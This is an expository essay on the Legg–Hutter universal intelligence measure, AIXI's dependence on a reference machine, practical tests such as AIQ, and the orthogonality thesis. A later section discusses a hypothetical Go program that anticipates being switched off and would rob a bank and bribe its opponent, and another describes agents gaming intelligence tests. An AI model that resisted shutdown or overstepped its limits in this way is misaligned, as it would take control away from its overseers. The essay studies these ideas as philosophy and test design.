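Suppose π is to keep pulling a familiar lever that gives 0.6 every round, and ε is ⅓. AIXI then assigns a probability of 0.75 to the hypothesis that leaving that lever brings zero reward forever. Suppose AIXI is also certain that, if the hypothesis is false, the other lever gives 1 every round. If a reward of 1 every round is worth 1, staying is worth 0.6 and switching is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

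| Probability of hell | Value of staying | Value of switching | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Switch |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.50 | Stay |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.25 | Stay |
| 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.001 | Stay |

After a thousand rounds with the familiar lever, the agent still assigns a probability of 0.75 to hell. If the other lever is safe, the agent misses out on 0.4 in reward every round and never finds out. It would try the other lever only if the familiar lever's reward fell below 0.25.

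AIXI can also fail to try an unknown lever because it thinks the lever is probably worthless. Here it avoids the other lever even though it believes that lever is certainly better if it is safe. It expects 0.6 per round and gets it, so its false belief is only about the action it never takes.

The same prior can make AIXI do badly at tasks that look easy. Suppose an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. Leike and Hutter point out that this problem affects Bayesian agents in general if their hypotheses can be reweighted freely. One exception they give is an agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes, in environments where it can always return to any earlier situation.

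### AIXI at the bottom of the ranking

A dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's value within any chosen margin of any computable policy's value, in every environment. With discounting, only a finite number of early cycles matter much, so the prior only has to keep AIXI following that policy during those cycles.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They start with AIXI's "twin sister", the agent with the lowest possible score, and put its first several actions in a table. The table is computable and scores almost as badly as the twin sister. A prior that is dogmatic about the table makes AIXI follow it.

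We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the reference machine used to score it. Suppose AIXI's first action is a. An environment can send any agent that starts with a to hell and any other agent to heaven, where every reward is 1. If the new reference machine gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε.

Conversely, every computable policy scores within any chosen margin of the maximum on some machine. That includes the policy of never doing anything.

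A heaven-and-hell mixture shows how arbitrary the score can be. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell, and leaves 0.001 for an ordinary universal mixture. An agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, even if it behaves absurdly afterwards, while one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001. No deterministic agent scores in between, and Leike and Hutter assume that agents are deterministic. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its first action would score about ½.

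This mixture also works under Legg and Hutter's 2007 rules if heaven gives a single reward of 1 rather than an endless series. Any deterministic agent, computable or not, can score close to the maximum if the mixture is built so that the agent's first action leads to heaven.

This is consistent with the proof that AIXI has the highest score, because the proof requires the agent and the score to use the same weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their theorems show that scores can differ completely between reference machines, but not that they differ much between the machines people would actually choose. The result would matter less if there were a principled way to exclude bad reference machines.

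### Limiting the length of translators

One might require the reference machine to be easy to translate to and from an ordinary machine U. This would limit how far anyone could shorten the programs for strange environments. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the translators for their own bad machines:

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run U's programs on it | Extra bits to run its programs on U |
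|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | m | Enough to describe U and m |
| Dogmatic prior | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | Enough to describe U, π and ε |

With ε = 0.001, programs written for U need only 10 more bits on the dogmatic machine. In the lever example, where ε is ⅓, they need 2 more. Programs written for the dogmatic machine need many more bits on U only if π is complicated, and "always take the same action" takes very few bits to describe.

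A limit on translators would therefore exclude some bad machines, such as the one that gives the indifference prior for agents with long lifetimes. It would also exclude Müller's machine with the million coin tosses, because an ordinary machine can imitate it only by storing all the tosses. But a limit loose enough to allow ordinary variation between programming languages would also allow machines that produce dogmatic priors in favor of doing nothing.

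The limit also depends on which machine one starts from. Someone who started from a dogmatic machine would find similar dogmatic machines simple and might exclude U if the limit were tight enough. Leike and Hutter say this proposal just moves the choice to the machine used for comparison. People who start from ordinary programming languages could still agree to reject many strange machines, but they would be relying on a preference they already shared.

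### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to find a standard that doesn't presuppose a starting machine, based on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The machine with the million coin tosses needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

This suggests a random walk among universal machines. A universal machine receives random bits, and after each bit the walk moves to the machine that the original would now be imitating if the rest of the input were a program. The walk is restricted to universal machines. If it settled into a stationary distribution, in which each machine has a stable long-run share of the visits, those shares could serve as weights. They wouldn't depend on where the walk began, and machines that are hard to imitate would get small shares.

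Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof uses an infinite series of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃, .... Machine Mᵢ reads the next i bits. If they are all 0s, it imitates an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it imitates the next machine in the series. Each Mᵢ is universal because it can run any program after reading i 0s. The chance of continuing along the series is ½ at M₁, ¾ at M₂ and ⅞ at M₃. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of moving along the series forever without returning. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus that keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself.

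Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, a particular string of bits resets every machine in the set to the same universal machine, so the walk keeps returning there. But someone has to choose the string and the machine.

Müller's more general objection is that complexity depends on how things are named. A physicist could record the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions before or after their velocities. A program can convert either record into the other, but the two strings may have different complexities. Consistently renaming the outputs turns any set of machines that has a stationary distribution into another such set, and nothing in the mathematics makes either set more natural. Treating all names equally doesn't work either, because infinitely many strings would then need the same probability, which would have to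 be zero.

Müller concludes that no method can eliminate the dependence on a machine. The theorems show this for stationary distributions, and the argument about names makes it plausible for other methods. But the argument doesn't establish how much ambiguity has to remain. For example, swapping all the 0s and 1s requires only a short addition to a program.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine and measuring a program by its physical length. This would at least tie the score to the world in which real agents operate. The paper admits difficulties with this definition of complexity. One is that someone would still have to decide which arrangements of matter count as programs and which events count as their outputs, which would bring back Müller's problem with names.

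Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes the score's dependence on the reference machine to treating an agent as software, whose behaviour depends on whatever interprets it. Bennett instead describes mind, body and environment as parts of one system, and argues that a learner should choose the "weakest" rule that fits the examples seen so far, the one compatible with the most possible outcomes, rather than the shortest. Bennett derives an upper limit on intelligent behaviour from this and calls it objective.

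The limit holds only for a fixed "abstraction layer", a finite vocabulary for describing situations, and only if all tasks expressible in it are equally likely. A vocabulary with ten terms for the brightness of a lamp can express more tasks about the lamp than one with only "on" and "off". Bennett's proposal therefore replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a vocabulary.

Another candidate, Hibbard's ordinary numerical programming language, would give the score a familiar basis, but there are many such languages. Alexander and colleagues say that asking for a good reference machine amounts to asking what makes a programming language good in itself, and they call such properties "elusive". Their own candidate, symmetry between reward and punishment, removes one kind of bias but still lets a machine give almost all the weight to a single environment and its dual.

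### Adding exploration

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proposes exploration as a remedy for the 2015 result, since a dogmatic agent may do badly because it never tests its pessimistic beliefs. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one environment at random, according to its current weights. It acts as if it were certain of that environment for long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward, and then picks again. The paper proves that this agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks towards zero in every environment in the class, whatever positive weights it starts with.

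In the lever example, each time the agent picks a hypothesis, it has a one-in-four chance of picking the one in which the other lever is safe. When it does, it pulls that lever. If the lever is safe, a single reward of 1 disproves the threat of hell, and the agent earns 1 per round from then on. The dogma usually lasts only a few picks.

A stronger dogma lasts much longer. If the probability of hell is 0.999, the agent needs 1,000 picks on average before it tries the other lever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the next 90 rounds carry 99% of the remaining weight, so if every pick lasts that long, the agent waits about 90,000 rounds. A score with the same discount factor gives practically no weight to rewards that late, so exploration corrects what the agent eventually learns without noticeably improving its score.

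Thompson sampling also loses reward if the threat is real. By the agent's own estimate in the original lever example, AIXI's policy of staying is worth 0.6. Thompson sampling switches at once with probability 0.25, and switching is worth 0.25. Otherwise it earns 0.6 for at least the first stretch, so its value is about 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.51. If hell exists, the agent will eventually end up there. It will then satisfy the definition of asymptotic optimality, because nothing it could do from that point would earn more. Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes to show that the total reward lost grows more slowly than time.

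In a dangerous world, such exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates the agent. To avoid this, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but is not guaranteed to do better. In the example with two levers, it could keep getting 0.6 forever if the mentor never tried the other lever.

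These results concern how to build an agent and do not change the measure. An agent that explores well still has a different score on each reference machine, and its score will be low on a machine that gives most weight to environments where its most likely first action leads to hell, however much it learns later.

### Shaping the prior with data

A prior could also come from experience. Genewein and colleagues write that the choice of machine may be a problem in practice as well as in theory. They suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a general predictor or agent on it.

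Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, works out an idealised version of this for predicting sequences. The predictor starts with a weight for every universal machine. After each document in a dataset, it multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave the document. Machines that predicted the data well gain weight relative to the others, and the resulting mixture is equivalent to the prior of some universal machine. Training on data therefore amounts to replacing one reference machine with another that suits the data better.

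Young also bounds the error that a poor start can cause. If the machine producing the documents has an initial weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor's total excess error is less than 100 bits, however many documents there are. Over 1,000 documents, that averages less than a tenth of a bit per document.

Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights, which is a choice of the same kind. Young acknowledges that the result depends on the starting weights just as an ordinary universal prior depends on its machine, and proves that averaging yields exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

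Young's theorems are about prediction, where the predictor's actions don't affect the data. For an agent, it matters whose behaviour the data record. A record of someone who pulled the other lever and went on earning rewards would refute the claim that the lever sends everyone to hell, but records of people who only ever pulled the familiar lever would not. Even a record that refutes this claim is consistent with the hypothesis that the other lever is dangerous only for this agent. That hypothesis probably has a longer program on an ordinary machine, but a suitably dogmatic set of starting weights could favour it anyway.

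Choosing the reference machine this way would give more weight to tasks that resemble the data. That may be sensible for judging which systems will be useful, but the resulting scale of intelligence would be specific to the world that the data describe.

### Scores relative to a stated machine

Some researchers don't regard the score's dependence on the reference machine as a defect. Alexander and Hutter suggest that it could reflect the fact that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that someone measuring chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. For prediction, *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* describes it as natural that the machine should express what an observer already knows. The paper reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

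This defence works better for a predictor than for a measure of intelligence. Two predictors can reasonably start with different background knowledge, and shared evidence will bring their forecasts together. No such process reconciles the scores of examiners who use different reference machines. They may agree on how every agent behaves in every environment and still rank the agents differently, because they weight the environments differently.

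Later work hasn't restored a ranking independent of the machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, from 2016, states that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues still described bad priors as a reason AIXI may never learn to act optimally, with added exploration as the remedy. Thompson sampling changes the agent, symmetry conditions exclude some machines, and Young's method uses data to choose among machines. Each reduces the problem in some respect, but none gives two examiners who start with different weights a reason to accept the same ones.

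An agent's universal intelligence score is defined only relative to a reference machine. Once an examiner names the machine, every environment has a definite weight, every agent has a definite score, and AIXI built on that machine has the highest score. A claim that one agent is more intelligent than another should therefore name the machine, and it is more convincing if the order holds on several reasonable machines. The order can't hold on every machine, because for any two agents that behave differently, some machine reverses it. Naming the machine also shows how much each goal counts, which the formula alone leaves open.

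## Tests built on the definition

Legg and Hutter left it to later researchers to develop tests, and two groups had started work on them within four years. Both had to change the definition to get something they could measure.

### What a test has to replace

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) list three obstacles to using the definition as a test. The score is a sum over infinitely many environments, the agent's interaction with each one never ends, and the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which no program can compute. A fourth obstacle is that, when the environments are run, some programs get stuck in a loop and never send another reward, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance.

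The obvious way to turn the definition into a practical test is to sample environments, stop after a fixed number of cycles, and replace K with something computable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that a sample drawn with weights of 2^(−K) may repeat the same few trivial environments. They estimate that environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. In complex environments, a very intelligent agent may score no better than a random one if it has too few cycles to find the pattern. The examiner therefore has to trade the number of environments against the time spent in each.

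### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoid calculating K, the complexity of each environment, by generating environment programs at random. Coin tosses produce short programs more often, in proportion to their weights, so a plain average of the agent's results estimates the score. The only difference from the definition is that this method counts every program for an environment, not only the shortest.

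Legg and Veness call their measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, write, and mark the start and end of a loop. They added a symbol for writing a random number and one for ending the program. The test then runs as follows:

1. Draw random symbols until the end symbol comes up.
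2. Delete pointless code, such as "+−", and discard the program if it never reads an action or never writes an output.
3. Discard it too if it needs more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.
4. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles, and record its average reward, on a scale from −100 to 100.
5. Repeat with new programs and average the results.

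Legg and Veness dropped the cap on total reward because nobody can tell whether an arbitrary program respects it. They also considered geometric discounting, but it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

One very simple program reads the agent's latest action and writes it as the reward. If the tape has five symbols, numbered 0 to 4, action 4 earns 100 and action 0 earns −100. A random bit at the start of each program determines whether the machine reverses the rewards. Agents that ignore rewards therefore have an AIQ of 0, just as they score 0 on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines.

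To save computing time, Legg and Veness grouped programs by length and symbol patterns, and did more runs in the groups where results varied most. This made the test about four times as efficient. The older C-test, which did calculate complexities, had needed more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

### Scores and replications

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq ignores observations, tracks the average reward for each action, and usually takes the one with the highest average so far. Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) sets its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI, plans by sampling possible futures.

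With 10,000 programs per test (fewer for MC-AIXI, which is slow to run) and 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked in that order, from Random at 0 to MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter episodes, all scores fell, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

The information scientist Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiment with newly generated programs and presented preliminary results in a talk in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016). The table gives the new scores minus the original ones. The margins of error are at most 0.7 points for the first four agents and 1.9 for MC-AIXI.

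| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 | −0.1 | −4.3 |

The order of the agents stayed the same. MC-AIXI's results differ more, probably because Legg and Veness didn't record which settings they used for it. Across 840 combinations of settings at 100,000 cycles, MC-AIXI averaged 47.5, but one group of 16 combinations averaged 27 and another of 192 averaged 52. Under the definition, each combination is a separate agent, so MC-AIXI doesn't have a single AIQ.

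In ranking simple agents, Legg and Hutter argued, without a proof, that an agent that plans two steps ahead outranks one that considers only the next reward. These runs also supply some of the missing evidence, since MC-AIXI averaged 39.8 when it planned one step ahead and 49.5 when it planned further. Among the versions that planned further and gradually reduced their exploration, more memory did not help. Those with the shortest memory averaged 51.9, and those with two or four times as much averaged 50.0. A bigger memory can represent more patterns but takes longer to fill, which is also why the two-step agent could do worse than the table learner.

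### What one machine can show

Legg and Veness also varied the machine. They used tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, let observations take up more cells, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the computing limit. They found no qualitative change, apart from slower learning with more symbols or longer observations.

The replication confirmed this for observations but not for actions. When more symbols gave the agents more possible actions, every agent's score fell except Freq's. MC-AIXI's score fell most, and the order of the agents changed. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to five symbols. If so, the lower scores would not reflect a flaw in the learning methods. But the score applies to agents with fixed settings, and a small change to the machine did alter their ranking.

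Legg and Veness call their result "one data point" and take some hope from the fact that BF was the first and only machine they tried. This fairly answers the suspicion that they searched for a machine that gave the results they wanted, but it doesn't show how often other reasonable machines would agree, and all the variants are still BF. As they note, a language like Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. Running the same six agents on three or four unrelated languages would be far more informative than testing another variant of BF. Even with more machines, the test could confirm expectations about simple programs but would have no independent standard to meet, because Legg and Veness judged it by whether agents they already considered more intelligent scored higher.

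The experiment bears on the worry that a few trivial environments decide the score. In a sample of 200,000 BF environments, just under 40% had programs of 10 symbols or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more. Programs of fewer than 5 symbols were dull, but by length 30 many environments seemed "quite incomprehensible" to Legg and Veness. If all ten symbols are equally likely, 30 symbols are about 100 bits. So even if Alexander is right that environments of up to 100 bits determine nearly the whole score, those environments needn't be trivial, and the estimate that the first 4 bits account for 95% of the score doesn't hold on this machine.

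In the full replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged AIQ reliable on the whole but sensitive to its settings. Vadinský found only modest differences between agents and suspected that the environments were not complex enough. Some sampled programs give rewards purely by chance or overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol, so they can't separate good agents from bad. Vadinský proposed identifying these programs by analysing their code, and a second 2018 paper used this kind of analysis to improve the environments. In a survey from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský still considered AIQ the most suitable practical test available.

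In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested VPG and PPO, two methods that train neural networks by reward. Given enough training time, their best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, which dates from 1989. The differences were large when training was short. Both methods started lower than Q-learning, and PPO improved faster than VPG. Vadinský and Zeman take this as a sign that the test is useful. It could equally mean that the test's small random programs contain little of the structure that neural networks are good at finding, in which case AIQ would fail to measure much of AI's progress since 1989.

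### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a single test for any system, whatever its speed or intelligence, that an examiner could stop at any time and still get an estimate. They call it an anytime test.

"Measuring Universal Intelligence: Towards an Anytime Intelligence Test" defines an environment's complexity as the length of its program in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond. A 20-bit program that needs up to 1,024 steps per cycle has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity (K), this measure is computable for a limited number of cycles, and it keeps slow environments out of the early part of the test.

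They also admit only environments that are balanced and reward-sensitive. A balanced environment gives a random agent an average reward of 0. In a reward-sensitive environment, the agent's choices can always affect its rewards within some number of steps. The agent may make an irreversible mistake, provided that its later actions still matter. Requiring reward-sensitivity rules out the heavens and hells of Leike and Hutter's constructions, but also some ordinary games, such as draughts, which has positions where every move loses. An examiner could fix this by giving more points for losing later.

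After each environment, the test adjusts the difficulty and the time allowed:

new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)
new time = old time × 1.5

Rewards lie between −1 and 1. An agent that averages 0.6 at complexity 10 moves up to complexity 13, and if it then averages −0.4, it drops to 10.4. An agent can't gain by failing on purpose to get back to easy environments, because the bad rewards that lower the complexity also count towards its final score, which is the average over all the environments.

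An agent could also use timing to cheat, by acting at random until it was ahead and then stopping. To prevent this, the test counts fewer of the agent's actions the longer it has been idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first minute of a ten-minute session and then does nothing, only the first move counts.

The first environment in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test lasts a microsecond. They intend speed to affect the score and say that it matters less as the test gets longer, but by their own figures its effect fades very slowly. A 20-minute test covers about 50 environments, and the first 35 last less than a second each. A person who can't act that fast gets 0 in all 35, and so can't score above 0.3 even with perfect results in the rest. After a year of testing, the limit would still be about 0.53. An examiner can start people with longer times, but then people's scores are no longer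 comparable with those of a fast program. A second version of the test avoids the problem by counting steps instead of seconds.

| | Legg–Hutter score | AIQ | Anytime test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | All computable ones that respect the cap | Random BF programs | Balanced and reward-sensitive ones |
| Emphasis | Shortest programs | Short programs | Whatever level the agent reaches |
| Slow environments | Count fully | Discarded | Count as more complex |
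| Agent's speed | Ignored | Ignored | Counts, except in the second version |

The anytime test departs furthest from the definition. It has no fixed weights, so two agents may face largely different environments. It is closer to the adaptive tests psychologists give people than to a sample from the Legg–Hutter sum.

### People and Q-learning on the same tasks

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues reported the first experiment with this approach in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). They gave the same tasks to 20 people and a Q-learning agent. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

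Each task takes place on a set of connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around by repeating a fixed sequence of moves and leave rewards and punishments in the cells they visit. The player also moves from cell to cell and collects whatever is there. It can see everything but doesn't know at first which character is which. A test had seven such tasks, with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 steps each. The 350 steps in total take a person about 20 minutes. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't reveal which character was Good or Evil. This was a simplified version of the anytime test, with no adaptation and no credit for speed.

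| | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

A random player would average 0. The difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant (P = 0.51). The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning, which excludes a large human advantage on these tasks. Both did worse when the characters' movements were more complex, and this correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

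Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and conclude that the test fails to reflect the real difference between it and people. The program had an advantage, because they had chosen its two parameters by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions on similar tasks with episodes of 10,000 steps, while the people were new to the tasks. Chollet later described this situation, in which developers supply the skill in advance. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blame the choice of environments, because a distribution that favours short descriptions produces simple patterns and hardly any rich interaction, so people can't build on earlier knowledge or deal with other minds. Legg and Veness offer a similar explanation, that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

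Most of this counts against the test. Good and Evil repeat a fixed loop and never react to the player, whereas the definition includes every computable opponent. Seven small puzzles and 350 steps are too little to represent that class.

Some of it does apply to the definition, though, because the definition also favours short programs. If a simple reference machine gives most of its weight to tasks like these, people may not score much higher than Q-learning on the full measure either, a possibility Legg and Hutter allowed for in 2007. Someone who finds it obvious that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning should then reject either the definition or the simple machine. A machine with a built-in encyclopaedia would probably restore the human lead, but it would also build in human concerns. The experiment can't settle whether to give up the definition, the simple machine or the ordinary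 judgement about people, but it makes it harder to keep all three.

### Games as environments

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose drawing the environments from a language for describing games. They admit that this makes the measure less general, but games are quick to run, have clear scores, and interest many people.

The test's main addition is an unscored learning phase. The agent practises for as long as it likes within a total time budget, then switches irreversibly to a phase in which its average result is its score. Scoring every attempt would make agents too cautious to explore, and scoring improvement would let an agent do well by playing badly at first. The learning phase also changes what the test measures, because missing rewards while learning lowers an agent's Legg–Hutter score, whereas in this test learning only uses up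 time.

Estimating the complexity of real games is difficult. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noted in 2010 that even tic-tac-toe takes about 40 rules in a standard game language, and that finding the shortest description was hard with the computing power of the time. They suggested counting rules instead.

### How researchers use the score today

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., 2026) uses the Legg–Hutter score as background for two informal terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually every task of human interest. The paper's example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

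They place AGI and ASI on a continuum that ends with AIXI, and argue that the exact thresholds don't matter as long as ASI scores significantly higher than AGI. They say their use of the score "is not literal" and is meant to indicate what happens as the set of tasks used to judge a system gets broader.

This modest use avoids most of the difficulties of measurement, but it still relies on systems having an order on the scale, and that order depends on the reference machine. Both informal terms also refer to human tasks, while the formal score covers all computable ones. A system could therefore surpass every human expert and still gain little in score under a reference machine that gives human tasks almost no weight. Genewein and colleagues warn that the abilities of real systems may be uneven compared with those of people, even if the score rises smoothly with computing power.

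A literal measurement of today's language-model agents would also be expensive. An AIQ run with 10,000 programs and 100,000 cycles each requires a billion actions. At a hundredth of a cent per action, the run would cost $100,000. Episodes of 1,000 cycles would reduce the cost to $1,000, but they favour agents that learn quickly over those that eventually learn more, as MC-AIXI's fall in the ranking showed.

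## What the definition implies for the orthogonality thesis

The definition can be used in an argument without measuring any agent's score. Its formula contains no particular goal, which seems to support what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that being intelligent doesn't commit an agent to wanting anything in particular.

### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

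The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may have too little memory for a very complex goal. To have a goal, an agent must connect it to the way it makes decisions, which may take some intelligence. And an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concludes from such cases that the thesis is false if taken literally, but defends a restricted version. This version covers only highly intelligent agents and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. It also excludes unmanageably complex goals, since an agent would be helpless if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down.

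Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. This is narrower than rationality as some philosophers understand it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for instance by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

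The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

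Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility. It doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choice.

### An argument in four steps

Hutter has put the definition and the thesis next to each other. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, present them in consecutive sections, though without deriving one from the other. A derivation might go like this:

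1. Intelligence is what the Legg–Hutter score measures.
2. A goal enters the framework as a reward function, which can vary freely while everything else stays the same.
3. For every reward function, some agent pursues it with nearly the greatest possible skill.
4. So a highly intelligent agent could have any final goal.

Armstrong makes a similar argument. Any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, AIXI is the best possible agent at collecting reward, and its method works for any reward signal. Armstrong infers that the orthogonality thesis seems true "in the extreme theoretical case", then tries to extend it to agents that could exist.

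No reward signal can represent certain goals, such as putting safety before any amount of money, and AIXI's skill depends on the choice of reference machine. Because of these two limits, the argument can at best show that intelligence is compatible with "more or less any" goal, which is all that Bostrom claimed. The larger difficulties concern what counts as intelligence, whether goals vary freely, and what it means for an agent to have a goal.

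### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt it for general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal, and they cite Legg and Hutter's informal definition as an example. General intelligence is the kind people have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

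Müller and Cannon criticise the argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival. They think the argument relies on general intelligence to predict that machines will escape human control, but on instrumental intelligence to claim that such machines could have any goal. To show the tension, they imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a system that can think about such things outside the game would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

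Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental. The program could consider whether some things matter more than Go without accepting that they do. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "matters more" means "does more for the agent's goal", it is equally false, for this program, that anything matters more than winning. If it means "matters more to people", the program can agree and go on playing.

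Häggström gives a similar account of how an agent would reconsider its final goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, its present goal. It would therefore choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has.

This reply works for an agent with a single, stable final goal, but people don't seem to be like that. Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. Müller and Cannon could answer that this assumes a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which they deny. Häggström partly concedes this. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch, Häggström answered that an agent that switched for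 this reason would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular.

According to Häggström, the reply fails if three contested claims in moral philosophy are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

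The Legg–Hutter score gives credit for some moral reasoning. One environment might be an ethics exam that rewards the answers a panel of philosophers would approve. AIXI would learn to give those answers, but it would learn to give the opposite ones in an environment that rewarded them. The score therefore gives credit for working out what others consider right, but not for caring about it. Anyone who thinks that caring is part of intelligence should reject the claim that the score measures intelligence. Bostrom defends the narrower concept on practical grounds, arguing that a system could fail some demanding standard of rationality and still be very powerful, and that its skill at reaching goals helps to predict its behaviour. I find this convincing as a reason to study instrumental skill, though it doesn't settle what the word "intelligence" means.

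Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that anyone who defines intelligence also has to judge goals. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one used to evaluate as well as describe, like "health". On their view, definitions of human-level AI always depend on assumptions about which goals are worthwhile. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to "economically valuable work", which ranks other work lower. Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to make coffee in an ordinary American home, while other definitions leave out physical tasks.

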